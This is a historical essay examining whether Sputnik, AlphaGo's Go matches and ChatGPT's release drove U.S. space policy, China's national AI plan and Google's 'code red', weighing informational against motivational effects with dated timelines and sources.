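In May 1946 Project RAND, a research group inside the Douglas Aircraft Company, issued its first report, *Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship*. RAND thought the United States could launch a satellite by 1951, and predicted that the launch would affect world opinion about as much as the atomic bomb had. In March 1948 military reviewers agreed that a satellite was clearly feasible, but they could find no use that would justify the cost and recommended waiting.

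The idea revived with the International Geophysical Year, a programme of joint research by nearly 70 countries that would begin in July 1957. In May 1955 the National Security Council, the president's main forum for defence and foreign policy, considered NSC 5520, a paper proposing a satellite of 5 to 10 pounds for about $20 million. The paper, attached to the council's *Implications of the Soviet Earth Satellite for U.S. Security* (1957), warned that the first nation to launch would gain "considerable prestige and psychological benefits", and that a Soviet first might weaken other countries' will to resist communism. Nelson Rockefeller, an adviser to President Eisenhower, added a letter calling the project a race that the country must not lose.

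The White House press secretary announced the plan that July in the *Statement by James C. Hagerty* (1955). The Soviet Union soon said it would launch satellites too.

Ryan and Keeley (2017) show in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* that the CIA followed the Soviet project closely. In 1955 the agency estimated that the Soviets could launch a simple satellite in 1958, and in March 1957 it moved that date up to 1957. But it acknowledged in a 1958 review that it had never predicted they would do so. Eloise Page, who collected scientific intelligence, recalled knowing by May 1957 that the launch would fall between 20 September and 4 October, but the colonel who could have circulated her information refused because it came from Soviet sources. Ryan and Keeley found no report that early, although one from July gives September or October.

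They wrote in the CIA's own journal about a failure the press had blamed on the agency, but the documents they quote support their account.

### Sand in the fourth stage

In September 1954 the Army and Navy proposed Project Orbiter, which would have used existing rockets to launch a payload of about 9 kilograms, according to Drew Ex Machina's *America's First Satellite Almost* (2015). The administration instead chose Vanguard, a Navy project with better scientific instruments and a new rocket that would not be ready before 1958.

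Ryan and Keeley attribute Eisenhower's approach to his wish to keep missile technology secret, avoid slowing the missile programmes, and establish that a satellite could lawfully pass over any country. This last aim has often been treated as the hidden reason for choosing Vanguard, but committee records opened later suggest that it had little influence and that the Army's rocket very nearly won.

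On 20 September 1956 the Army launched its first Jupiter-C from Cape Canaveral. The rocket was almost identical to the one that carried the first American satellite 16 months later, according to Invention & Technology's *How America Chose Not To Beat Sputnik Into Space*. Its dummy fourth stage climbed to 682 miles. Spaceline's *Jupiter C Fact Sheet* explains that this stage carried sand as ballast so that the Army could not "accidentally" launch a satellite before Vanguard.

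A live fourth stage would probably have put an American satellite in orbit more than a year before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. But it might have failed, as the fourth stage did on the Army's second satellite launch in March 1958.

By May 1957, Vanguard's expected cost had risen to $110 million. Minutes of the National Security Council (1957) for that month show Eisenhower complaining that scientists were "gold-plating" the instruments before anyone had put a satellite in orbit. He pointed out that national prestige depended on reaching orbit, not on the instruments, so he understood the argument in NSC 5520. But nobody wanted to provide the money. The defence secretary, Charles Wilson, said the programme had "too many promoters and no bankers". Eisenhower decided the country could not back out, and told the scientists to look for savings.

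### What 184 pounds revealed

Sputnik weighed 184 pounds, nearly nine times as much as the 21-pound sphere planned for Vanguard. When the National Security Council (1957) met on 10 October, Eisenhower mentioned a suggestion that the decimal point in Sputnik's weight was misplaced, but nobody at the meeting seemed to doubt the figure.

The weight mattered because a satellite in low orbit travels at nearly 8 kilometres a second, only a little faster than an intercontinental warhead. A rocket that can put 184 pounds into orbit can therefore send a heavier load across an ocean. In late August the Soviet Union had announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile, and the CIA had told members of Congress that it could neither confirm nor deny the claim. Sputnik, launched on the same type of rocket, made the claim much easier to believe. Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, told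 the council that Soviet long-range rocketry was more advanced than the United States had thought.

Americans could not tell from Sputnik's weight how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, how accurate they would be, or whether their warheads would survive reentry. The dummy warhead in the August test had broken up. Soviet designers had made their rocket so powerful because they expected it to carry a very heavy hydrogen bomb. American warheads were lighter and needed less thrust, so the Soviet rocket's advantage in launching satellites did not necessarily make it a better missile.

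Quarles's conclusion depended on technical evidence, but it was mainly news about a threat. An American engineer with a fixed budget would have built much the same satellite with or without this news. So under the narrow definition of "informational", the effect of discovering Soviet rocket power was mostly motivational.

### Permission to launch

Neil McElroy, about to take over as defence secretary, was visiting the Army's rocket centre in Alabama when news of Sputnik arrived. At dinner that evening, the centre's commander, General John Medaris, and its chief engineer, Wernher von Braun, lobbied him to let the Army launch a satellite, as the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Jupiter C* recounts. The Army had eight spare Jupiter-C rockets. Von Braun promised a launch within 60 days. Medaris changed this to 90, according to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*. The next day, Medaris told von Braun to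 start preparing quietly without waiting for approval, according to Popular Science's *The Interservice Rivalry that Delayed America's First Satellite Launch*.

Eisenhower was not ready to change his plans. At the council meeting of 10 October he told officials to say that the country had a good plan and would stick to it. Arthur Larson, another adviser, asked whether the United States should try to be first with the next breakthrough, such as a manned satellite or a trip to the moon. Eisenhower replied that the country could not try to outdo the Soviet Union in every field.

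Eisenhower was more willing to spend on weapons. In August the Defense Department had set out to choose between two similar intermediate-range missiles, Thor and Jupiter, and a committee was still arguing about them when Sputnik went up. The launch did not make either missile any better, but according to a *History* of the Jupiter programme, it was "the overriding factor" in the decision to keep both. Eisenhower approved that decision on the same day that he defended the satellite plan.

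On 3 November the Soviet Union launched Sputnik II, which weighed about 1,100 pounds and carried a dog. Five days later, McElroy ordered the Army to launch a satellite. On 6 December a Vanguard rocket rose a few feet, lost thrust and fell back. On 31 January 1958, 84 days after McElroy's order, the Army put Explorer 1 into orbit with a modified Jupiter-C.

Von Braun's team already had a rocket that could launch a satellite, but it had needed permission to use it. It received that permission after Sputnik and launched Explorer 1, the first American satellite, on 31 January 1958. Vanguard succeeded on 17 March. If Vanguard would have succeeded on that date without Sputnik, then Sputnik brought the first American satellite forward by only about six weeks.

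The change in priorities was larger. NSC 5520 had required that satellites not delay major defence programmes. Gleason's *Memorandum of Discussion at 352nd NSC Meeting* records that on 22 January 1958 the council put satellites on the same priority list as intercontinental missiles and overrode the conflicting parts of NSC 5520.

### New agencies and old proposals

The National Archives' summary of the *Memorandum of Conference with President Eisenhower on October 8, 1957* (1957) presents the laws that created NASA and expanded education as results of the competition Sputnik exposed. Both laws passed within a year of the launch, but some of the main responses had a much longer history than others.

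| Response | Date and approximate money | What existed before October 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer 1 | January 1958, using spare rockets | The rocket, and a proposal from 1954 |
| ARPA, a military research agency | February 1958; $520 million at first | Space and missile-defence projects in the armed services |
| National Defense Education Act | September 1958; $1 billion over four years | Years of proposals for federal aid to education |
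| NASA, the civilian space agency | October 1958; $330 million in its first year | An aviation research agency with about 8,000 staff |
| National Science Foundation | From $40 million to $134 million in one year | A budget that had already risen from $16 million in 1956 |

The education act is the best example of a policy window. Two Democrats from Alabama, Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott, had wanted federal money for students long before Sputnik. Their opponents feared federal control of schools, and many southern politicians feared the money would come with orders to desegregate. After Sputnik, supporters could describe scholarships as a defence measure. Stewart McClure, the chief clerk of Hill's committee, later took credit for putting "defense" in the title.

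ARPA and NASA look more like new ideas. McElroy seems to have settled on a single agency for advanced military projects only after the launch, although much of ARPA's early work came from the Army, Navy and Air Force. NASA grew out of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, whose laboratories were already studying very high-speed flight, but there seems to have been no serious plan to turn the committee into a civilian space agency before October 1957. Without Sputnik, some of the same people would probably still have done space research, but with less money and perhaps under military control.

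The growth in science budgets is harder to attribute to Sputnik. The National Science Foundation's funding more than tripled after Sputnik, but it had already more than doubled in a single year before the launch. Early in 1958 Eisenhower told Republican leaders in Congress that he had set aside "a very generous $5 billion" for research, according to the State Department's *Record of Legislative Leadership Meeting*. Research spending was already rising before Sputnik, so the launch cannot explain the whole sum.

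NASA's budget did not become very large until the 1960s. President Kennedy decided in May 1961 to send astronauts to the moon, six weeks after a Soviet cosmonaut became the first person in space. That flight revived Larson's question, which had gone without a large budget for more than three years.

### Was the public frightened?

Opinion surveys suggest that the public reacted more calmly to Sputnik than Ryan and Keeley imply when they write that Americans "panicked". The reactions they quote come from newspapers and members of Congress. In a Gallup poll taken in Washington and Chicago soon after the launch, about half of respondents thought Sputnik was a blow to American prestige, and about 60% expected the United States, rather than the Soviet Union, to make the next great scientific advance. The psychologist Donald Michael reviewed the evidence in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1960 and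 found much less public alarm than political leaders had described. Results from two cities can't be generalized to the whole country, though, and people may have been more worried than they told interviewers.

Historians disagree about where the alarm came from. Walter McDougall, in a 1985 history of the space age, called the press reaction a "media riot", but he thought Sputnik had transformed the government's relationship with technology. Robert Divine, in *The Sputnik Challenge* (1993), treats the public's fear as real. He thinks Eisenhower judged the military balance soundly, but faults him for failing to calm the public. Yanek Mieczkowski, in *Eisenhower's Sputnik Moment* (2013), thinks most Americans took the news calmly at first, and puts more of the blame for the alarm on journalists, Democrats and others who could gain from a crisis.

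Mieczkowski's explanation fits the polls better, and the politicians did see an opportunity. On 17 October George Reedy, an aide to the Democratic Senate leader Lyndon Johnson, passed on advice that the issue could "blast the Republicans out of the water" and make Johnson president. Johnson, who had already joked that the American satellite might have "chrome trim and automatic windshield wipers", opened Senate hearings in November. Senator Stuart Symington, who had been saying for some time that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, asked for a special session of Congress, a missile "czar" and more defence spending.

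The armed services had their own plans to promote. In October the Army proposed a series of satellites that would carry television equipment and eventually lead to a 300-pound surveillance satellite, according to the *History* of the Jupiter missile.

But these people were reacting to a real event, which anyone with a suitable radio could hear. Divine's criticism of Eisenhower also has some merit, because the president kept his most reassuring evidence secret. Photographs from U-2 spy planes had shown him that the Soviet Union was not far ahead in long-range missiles. In November, CIA director Allen Dulles advised him to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, but Eisenhower refused.

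### The missile gap

The "missile gap" was the belief that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, many more intercontinental missiles than the United States. After Sputnik, a panel of missile experts told the CIA that the United States was two to three years behind. But in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, science adviser James Killian tells Eisenhower that American missiles have progressed faster than anyone foresaw in 1953 and 1954.

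In August 1958 intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial capacity to have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. Like the satellite estimate, this was an estimate of what the Soviet Union could do. The satellite estimate had proved right because Soviet leaders wanted to launch as soon as they could. But they built missiles far more slowly than they could have, because their first model was large, slow to prepare and expensive to base.

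High estimates also seemed safer than low ones. The National Security Council's *Memorandum of discussion at the 365th NSC meeting of the NSC* records somebody remarking in May 1958 that it "might be well" to overestimate Soviet missiles. George Kistiakowsky, a scientist advising the government, answered that his group had made every effort to avoid exaggeration. The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles, tended to produce the highest figures. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

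Satellite photographs settled the question. The Eisenhower Library's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1958) records that on 7 February 1958, Killian and Edwin Land, the founder of Polaroid, proposed a satellite that would photograph the ground and drop its film in a capsule. A capsule first brought back pictures of the Soviet Union in August 1960. By September 1961, American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and later evidence put the true number at about four. The United States had several times as many, so the gap was in its favour.

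Sputnik's weight was good evidence of Soviet rocket power. Many Americans also treated it as evidence of how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, though it was of almost no use for predicting that. By the time the supposed missile gap turned out not to exist, the United States had committed itself to large missile programmes, and it did not cancel them.

### What the engineers gained

American scientists learned something from Sputnik. Alan Waterman, the director of the National Science Foundation, told the council that tracking the satellite would help them decide how high to send their own. At Johns Hopkins University, the physicists William Guier and George Weiffenbach worked out Sputnik's orbit from changes in the frequency of its radio signal as it passed. They could have used an American satellite's signals in the same way, but none had been launched yet. In 1958 their colleague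 Frank McClure realised that the method could work in reverse, so that a ship could find its own position from the signals of a satellite whose orbit was known. This led to Transit, the Navy's satellite navigation system.

Sputnik also eased a legal worry about flying satellites over other countries. It had passed over almost every country without a protest, and Quarles told the council that the Soviets had therefore been "very helpful" in establishing freedom of outer space. The United States could now send reconnaissance satellites over Soviet territory with less fear of an objection. This gave the government another reason to go ahead with them, although engineers did not need the precedent to build one.

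By the private-news test, Sputnik comes closer than Hiroshima to being a purely motivational case. Eisenhower had received most of the secret intelligence before the launch, yet he had left the Army's rocket in storage and worried about Vanguard's cost. If the CIA had privately added the satellite's exact weight, he might have raised his estimate of Soviet missiles and kept both Thor and Jupiter. But it is hard to imagine that intelligence alone leading him to found NASA or ask Congress for $1 billion for education. He did not want a race even after the launch, so much of the extra urgency had to come from Congress and the press, which had never seen the intelligence.

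## Did AlphaGo cause China's national AI plan?

Chinese engineers had started work on a national AI strategy before DeepMind told the public about AlphaGo, its program for playing the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Sixteen months later the Chinese government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Despite the earlier work, many writers treat the match as the cause of the plan and call it China's Sputnik moment.

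### From Fan Hui to Ke Jie

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. They usually have far more legal moves than chess players, so a computer cannot explore them all. AlphaGo narrowed the search with two neural networks, one that suggested promising moves and another that estimated who was winning. It used Monte Carlo tree search to explore the most likely lines of play. *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) explains that AlphaGo learned from human games and then by playing against itself.

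On 27 January 2016 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in a closed match the previous October. It published the method in *Nature* at the same time. The paper did not include the program's code or weights, but specialists could learn enough from it to build something similar.

AlphaGo then played Lee Sedol in Seoul from 9 to 15 March and won 4–1. In May 2017 a stronger version beat Ke Jie, a Chinese player then ranked first in the world, 3–0 in Wuzhen, China.

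Engineers could therefore read the method in January, while most other people took notice only in March. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that the year's largest jump in searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, came right after AlphaGo beat Lee. This gap makes it easier than usual to separate the informational effect from the motivational one, but not perfectly. Lee was a much stronger player than Fan, so engineers also learned from the March match that the method could go well beyond the results in the paper. The match also came only six weeks after the paper, too soon to conclude that the Chinese government would have ignored the paper.

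### The Sputnik story

Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who once ran Google's business in China, did much to spread the idea of a Chinese Sputnik moment. In an extract from his book *AI Superpowers* published by the Asia Society, he notes that the government issued its plan less than two months after Ke Jie resigned his last game against AlphaGo. He also describes students crowding into AI courses and founders rebranding their companies to join the boom.

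Two professors who had advised the government on the plan gave the *New York Times* a similar account in 2017. According to Ding, they called AlphaGo's mastery of Go a "Sputnik moment" that made officials immediately reconsider the country's AI strategy. An article carried by the think tank CNAS (2017) adds that the professors thought the games spurred politicians to invest.

Later writers made stronger claims. An essay for Harvard's Belfer Center compares the shock of AlphaGo to that of Sputnik. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* claims that China learned from AlphaGo both that AI would decide economic and military superiority and that China was behind.

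The two professors are the best witnesses, because they had talked to the officials involved. Lee had less direct knowledge of the government's decisions, and as an investor in Chinese AI companies he gained from the idea that the whole country had mobilised behind them.

His emphasis on Ke Jie's defeat is also the weakest part of the story. Mozur and Markoff's *Is China Outsmarting America in A.I.?* (2017) appeared in the *New York Times* on 27 May 2017, the day of Ke Jie's last game. In a passage quoted by Slashdot, it reports that China had already spent billions on research and was "readying a new multibillion-dollar initiative". The match had only just ended, so it cannot have prompted the government to start preparing that initiative. If AlphaGo caused the plan, it must have done so mainly through the match in Seoul.

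### What was already under way

| Date | AlphaGo | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | | "Internet Plus" policy includes AI; engineers discuss "AI 2.0" |
| October 2015 | Beats Fan Hui in private | |
| 21 December 2015 | | Chinese Academy of Engineering approves the AI 2.0 study |
| 27 January 2016 | Result and method published | |
| 9–15 March 2016 | Beats Lee Sedol | |
| 22 March 2016 | | AI 2.0 study formally begins |
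| May 2016 | | AI 2.0 group proposes a national programme; four agencies issue a three-year AI plan |
| October 2016 | | US government publishes the first of three AI reports |
| February 2017 | | AI 2.0 becomes a national "megaproject" |
| 23–27 May 2017 | Beats Ke Jie | |
| 20 July 2017 | | China publishes its national plan |

Internet Plus was a broad programme for bringing the internet into other industries. The government's guidelines for it already called for faster breakthroughs in core AI technology, according to *关于发展我国人工智能技术与产业的建议* (Deng, 2016), a Tsinghua University computer scientist's proposal for developing Chinese AI. The three-year plan of May 2016 grew out of this policy and aimed to create an AI market worth hundreds of billions of yuan. AlphaGo's match in Seoul took place two months before the plan appeared and might have sped it up, but the policy behind the plan was older.

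The AI 2.0 study is more important, because it led directly to the national plan. Pan Yunhe, a computer graphics specialist and former president of Zhejiang University, headed the study. The most detailed dates come from his colleague Fei Wu's lecture slides, *交叉汇聚推动人工智能创新发展* (Wu, 2019). Pan discussed the idea with two other senior engineers in July 2015, three months before AlphaGo played Fan Hui. The Academy approved the study five weeks before DeepMind announced the result of that match. Wu had an interest in making his colleagues look far-sighted, but he could not easily have misdated a formal decision by the Academy.

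Companies were lobbying too. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, had proposed a national AI project called "China Brain" in March 2015. Deng reports that a year later, Li and the head of the speech-recognition company iFlytek used China's annual political meetings to press for AI to become a national strategy. The meetings overlapped with the match in Seoul, which may have helped their case.

In a survey of China's national AI plan, AI researchers from 12 Chinese institutions give its period as 2015–2030, although the government did not publish the plan until 2017 (Synced, 2020).

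### The week after Seoul

Pan's group held its opening meeting in Beijing on 22 March 2016, a week after Lee's last game. There it decided to go beyond a study and ask the national leadership to start a major research programme called "China AI 2.0". It submitted the proposal in mid-May, and on 17 July it met in Shanghai to hear how the leaders had responded.

If AlphaGo changed Chinese policy, it most likely did so at this point. The group already had its subject, its members and the Academy's approval, and politicians had just watched a foreign machine win at an ancient Chinese game. The situation fits Kingdon's concept of a policy window well. But Wu attributes the decision to officials' advice that the group should produce useful applications along the way instead of waiting until the end, and he doesn't mention AlphaGo.

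The Academy did not formally accept the finished study that the plan came from until April 2018, nine months after the government had published the plan. This may only have been slow paperwork, but it is what one would expect if politicians had become impatient.

Other evidence suggests that the government was in less of a hurry. In July 2016, four months after the match, it announced 15 science and technology megaprojects to run until 2030, on subjects such as quantum communication and neuroscience. AI was not among them, and officials added it in February 2017. The United States had created ARPA and launched a satellite within four months of Sputnik, so if AlphaGo had shocked China as much, that should have been enough to get AI onto the list. However, the list may have been almost finished by March, and it was unusual to add a sixteenth project later.

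The technical content of the plan owed little to AlphaGo. Pan's study had separate groups for AI based on big data, the combined intelligence of crowds, the joint analysis of text, images and sound, cooperation between people and machines, and autonomous vehicles and robots. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) lists the same five subjects among the plan's goals for 2020. Pan's 2016 article uses AlphaGo as an example of turning large amounts of data into knowledge, alongside software for cooling data centres. As with Kurchatov's four lines of work after Hiroshima, the engineers kept their existing programme and asked for more support.

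Chinese specialists had evidence besides AlphaGo that AI was advancing. Deng's article opens with the match but bases its technical case on image recognition, where the best system's error rate on a standard test had fallen from 15.3% in 2012 to 3.08% in February 2016, below the human rate of 5.1%. He thought the leading Chinese groups were not a generation behind foreign ones. His recommendations included special chips, national data centres, and Chinese versions of DARPA (as ARPA is now called) and Los Alamos. None of these has much to do with Go, but the match was a good occasion to ask for them.

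### Other reasons for a plan

Ding argues that Chinese AI policy began before the plan of July 2017, which formalised work that companies, ministries and local governments had already started and made it clear that the national leadership supported it. Tianjin, for example, had announced a $5 billion fund for the AI industry a month before the plan's release. He also finds that China gained more AI companies, and more investment in them, in 2014–2016 than in all earlier years combined. Part of this growth came before AlphaGo's match in March 2016, so AlphaGo cannot have caused all of it.

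He considers economic benefit the main motive. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers likewise attributes the plan to China's tradition of development planning. Officials hoped AI would raise productivity and help with problems such as the cost of health care in an ageing country. He compares the plan to a wish list for Santa and contrasts it with the American moon programme, which had one simple goal. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster add a bureaucratic motive. China's science ministry was losing influence, and a national AI plan gave it a new role.

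American policy probably influenced the plan as well. Baidu searches rose sharply again after the Obama administration's first AI report, and Ding cites analysts who saw similarities between the American reports and the Chinese plan. Like Truman's announcement of the hydrogen bomb program, the reports revealed what the United States intended to do without demonstrating a new capability. They may also have given Chinese officials a model for how to write such a plan.

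The plan's stated reasons fit this explanation. In the opening account of the strategic situation, the State Council, China's cabinet, wrote that the major developed countries had made AI a national strategy and that China had to take the initiative. It then turned to economic growth and public services, without mentioning AlphaGo. The omission is weak evidence, since the State Council was unlikely to justify a national strategy by citing an American company's success at a board game. But AlphaGo also plays a small part in a less formal account, a 2018 lecture to senior legislators by the computer scientist Tan Tieniu, translated as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018). Tan discusses the plan alongside other countries' strategies and uses AlphaGo only as an example of good research.

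### What the generals saw

Chinese military thinkers seem to have taken AlphaGo more seriously than the planners did. In April 2016, members of the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, attended a workshop on the match and its implications for military command. Ding learned of the workshop from Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military. Kania told a US congressional commission that strategists in the People's Liberation Army expected AI to change the character of warfare, from "informatized" war, which depends on networks and data, to "intelligentized" war.

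Part of AlphaGo's effect on officers who studied the match was informational in a very general way, because they learned something about what machines could do, even if they could not have built one. Go rewards long-term judgement, and a program that could outplay Lee might one day advise a commander. The match could also mislead them, since Go has fixed rules and both players see the whole board, while a commander has to guess where the enemy is. Chinese officials evidently understood this difference, since Wu's slides show that the programme's research guide for 2018 included decision-making in games with incomplete information.

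The Chinese military was also interested in AI before AlphaGo. It increased its investment after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy in 2014, which was meant to preserve the American military lead through new technology. AlphaGo gave officers who already believed in AI a vivid example. The 2017 plan, Kania points out, called for AI to support military command and equipment, so the officers' interest probably had some influence on it.

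### Fine Art

The technical knowledge spread by a different path. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, began building a Go program called Fine Art around the time of the match in Seoul. By the end of 2016, less than a year after the *Nature* paper, Fine Art was beating leading professionals in fast online games. In March 2017 it won the UEC Cup, a computer Go tournament in Tokyo, and then beat the Japanese professional Ichiriki Ryo. In January 2018 it beat Ke Jie after giving him a two-stone head start.

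Fine Art used the same basic combination of two networks and a tree search as AlphaGo. Before January 2016, researchers at Facebook had already combined a network that suggested moves with a tree search, but their program played only at the level of a strong amateur. Tencent's engineers learned from DeepMind's paper how to train a network that judged positions well, and that the full combination could beat a professional. In terms of the four-route example, they knew which route worked and could start on it at once. They still needed a lot of computing power, a large supply of games and a capable team.

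Nobody knows how long Tencent would have taken without the paper. The publicity may also have mattered, because Tencent's managers had more reason to pay for a Go program once hundreds of millions of people had heard of one. Fine Art was playing at professional strength months before the national plan existed, so the plan did not help spread this capability to China.

### South Korea's two days

South Korea reacted much faster. On 17 March 2016, two days after Lee's last game, the government announced it would spend 1 trillion won (about $860 million) on AI over five years. Lee was a national celebrity and had lost in the capital. President Park Geun-hye said the country was fortunate to have had the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late.

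An announcement made in two days must have drawn on existing work. Officials had apparently already been planning part of the package, including a research institute run with large companies. The institute opened later that year with backing from firms such as Samsung, Hyundai and Naver. It was unclear how much of the trillion won was new money.

The National Assembly impeached Park, the pledge's main sponsor, in December 2016 over an unrelated corruption scandal, and a new president took office in May 2017. His government announced its own AI research strategy a year later, with 2.2 trillion won over five years. The change of government makes it hard to trace how much of the money Park pledged was spent, or to credit the later and larger programme to AlphaGo.

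South Korea is a clearer case than China of a government reacting to the match, because its president said so and nothing else explains the timing of its response. China's response took much longer but had a more established organisation behind it. Most other governments did far less after the same match.

### How much did the matches change?

China would almost certainly have had a national AI plan without AlphaGo. The study that produced it was already approved, its subjects hardly changed, and the American reports would have pushed officials in the same direction a few months later.

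AlphaGo may well have brought the plan forward. Without it, Pan's group might have waited until its study ended in April 2018 to propose a programme. If the government had then taken the same 14 months to publish a plan, it would have appeared in mid-2019, about two years later than it did. Two years is an upper limit, and the actual effect was probably much smaller, possibly only a few months, because advisers often make proposals before a study ends and the group had other reasons to do so.

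AlphaGo's effect on the plan's size is harder to judge. The plan's best-known figures, such as a core AI industry producing 150 billion yuan a year by 2020, are targets for industrial output, not government budgets. Ding estimates that this target meant growing the industry tenfold in three years. Officials who had watched the matches may have been willing to set higher targets, but no earlier draft is available for comparison. For the Soviet bomb, Kurchatov's proposal of May 1945 makes such a comparison possible. Critics have described earlier megaprojects as existing programmes under another name, so some of the megaproject money may not have been new.

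AlphaGo's clearest effect was on public attention, which the government did not entirely welcome. The government banned Chinese news outlets from covering Ke Jie's match against AlphaGo, and Ding suggests it may have done so to spare the country's pride. If it had wanted a Sputnik moment to win support for its plan, it would have televised the games.

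## Why did ChatGPT alarm Google, which already had a chatbot?

Google owned DeepMind, so AlphaGo's victories made Google the company that others wanted to catch. The roles reversed on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI, a much smaller company, put its chatbot ChatGPT on a free website. Within a month, Google had declared a "code red" and moved staff from other projects to work on a response. Yet Google already had a comparable chatbot, built on a design its researchers had invented.

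### What Google had built

That design is the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers published in 2017. It is now the basis of most large language models, which write text by predicting one small piece after another, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the government's antitrust case over Google's dominance in search. In April 2022 Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, about three times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3.

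Google had already built chatbots. Employees could use an early one, Meena, until the company discontinued it, according to CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors*. In 2021 Google announced LaMDA, a model for dialogue, and warned that people could misuse it and that it might repeat biased or misleading information. In December 2022, Grant and Metz wrote in the *New York Times* that LaMDA could rival ChatGPT.

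Google let some members of the public try LaMDA, but only in restricted demonstrations, and invited several authors to test a writing assistant based on it. *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that one of them, the novelist Robin Sloan, found the assistant impressive at first and then disappointing "in a thousand little ways". Four weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, told the Associated Press that it would not yet be responsible for Google to let people produce text in bulk without controls.

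At a company meeting in December, an employee asked whether holding back LaMDA had been a "missed opportunity", according to Entrepreneur. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, replied that wrong answers carried more "reputational risk" for Google than for a small startup, so Google had to be more cautious.

The Justice Department offered another explanation in its antitrust case, arguing that Google had held back its chatbot technology to protect its search monopoly (Alba and Nylen, 2023, *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*). Advertising supplied more than 80% of Google's revenue, and someone who gets a complete answer from a chatbot has less reason to click on an ad. Google's head of search, Prabhakar Raghavan, testified that the company had worried about false and toxic answers.

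Both sides had a legal interest in their version, since the government needed to show that Google had harmed consumers and Google preferred to look responsible. Ghahramani's explanation is somewhat more credible because he gave it before Google had to explain losing to ChatGPT, but the antitrust case was already under way. The two explanations could both be true, because a company can worry about its reputation and its advertising at the same time. Both assume that Google had the technology and chose not to release it.

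### The method that caused no alarm

OpenAI had announced most of ChatGPT's method ten months earlier, in January 2022, with a model called InstructGPT. A paper with the details followed in March.

The method has three steps. First, people write good answers to sample requests, and the developers train a language model to imitate those answers. Next, people rank several of the model's answers to the same request, and the developers train a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, the developers adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the second model. OpenAI's evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

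InstructGPT was an important technical result that specialists noticed, and OpenAI made the models available to paying developers. In September 2022 DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot it had trained with human feedback in a similar way, but it did not release Sparrow to the public. Google does not seem to have declared a "code red" over InstructGPT.

OpenAI described ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained by the same methods with slightly different data. InstructGPT is therefore rather like the secret file in the private-news test, except that anyone could read about it. Google's engineers had known most of the technical facts for months before ChatGPT's release, and its leaders had not changed their policy. The comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT used a newer underlying model and was better at conversation, and some of Google's later reaction may have come from seeing how much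 better it was.

### What ChatGPT revealed

Google learned from ChatGPT how many people wanted to talk to a language model. OpenAI reported a million users within five days of launch. Dean told employees that ChatGPT "really strikes a need that people seem to have", according to 9to5Google (2022). InstructGPT could not have shown this public demand, because its users were mostly developers who already knew what they wanted from a language model.

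ChatGPT also showed how many errors people would put up with. It invented facts and sources, and millions of people kept using it. Google's managers had good reason to expect a worse reaction. Two weeks before ChatGPT's launch, Meta had put Galactica, a language model for scientists, on a public website, then taken it down after three days of criticism for its false but confident answers. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and people were far more forgiving.

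Neither discovery was technical, but they changed what Google expected to gain from releasing a chatbot and what it feared losing.

Google's engineers did learn something by comparing ChatGPT with LaMDA. According to CNBC, one was surprised that ChatGPT's answers in a coding interview would have earned it a junior engineering job. In one riddle, three women are in a room, two of them have just given birth, and the babies' fathers come in. LaMDA correctly counted seven people, while ChatGPT counted five. A few chosen examples can't establish which model was better, but they don't suggest that Google was years behind.

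### From "code red" to Gemini

Grant and Metz reported the "code red" in December 2022, based on an internal memo and audio recording. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had held several meetings on AI strategy and disrupted the work of many groups to respond to ChatGPT. Until a conference expected in May, teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments would help develop and release AI products.

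The Justice Department later linked the "code red" to Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and its plans to put ChatGPT's technology into the Bing search engine. The dates do not fit well, because the code red came before Microsoft and OpenAI announced their extended partnership in January 2023 and before the new Bing launched in February. Google could have anticipated the threat, since Microsoft was already OpenAI's main backer, but ChatGPT's popularity was apparently enough to start the response.

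On 20 January 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Google had called in its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had given up their executive posts in 2019. Google planned to introduce more than 20 products that year and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. The newspaper's sources for these plans were a slide presentation and two unnamed people, according to the passage in Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (2023).

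Managers also told the LaMDA team to prioritize a response to ChatGPT over its other projects and told some employees to skip unrelated meetings. CNBC based its account on internal documents and unnamed sources. Gizmodo's *Google Is Likely Testing Its Own ChatGPT-Style AI* notes that Google sent only a general statement about testing AI for safety and usefulness when asked to confirm the details.

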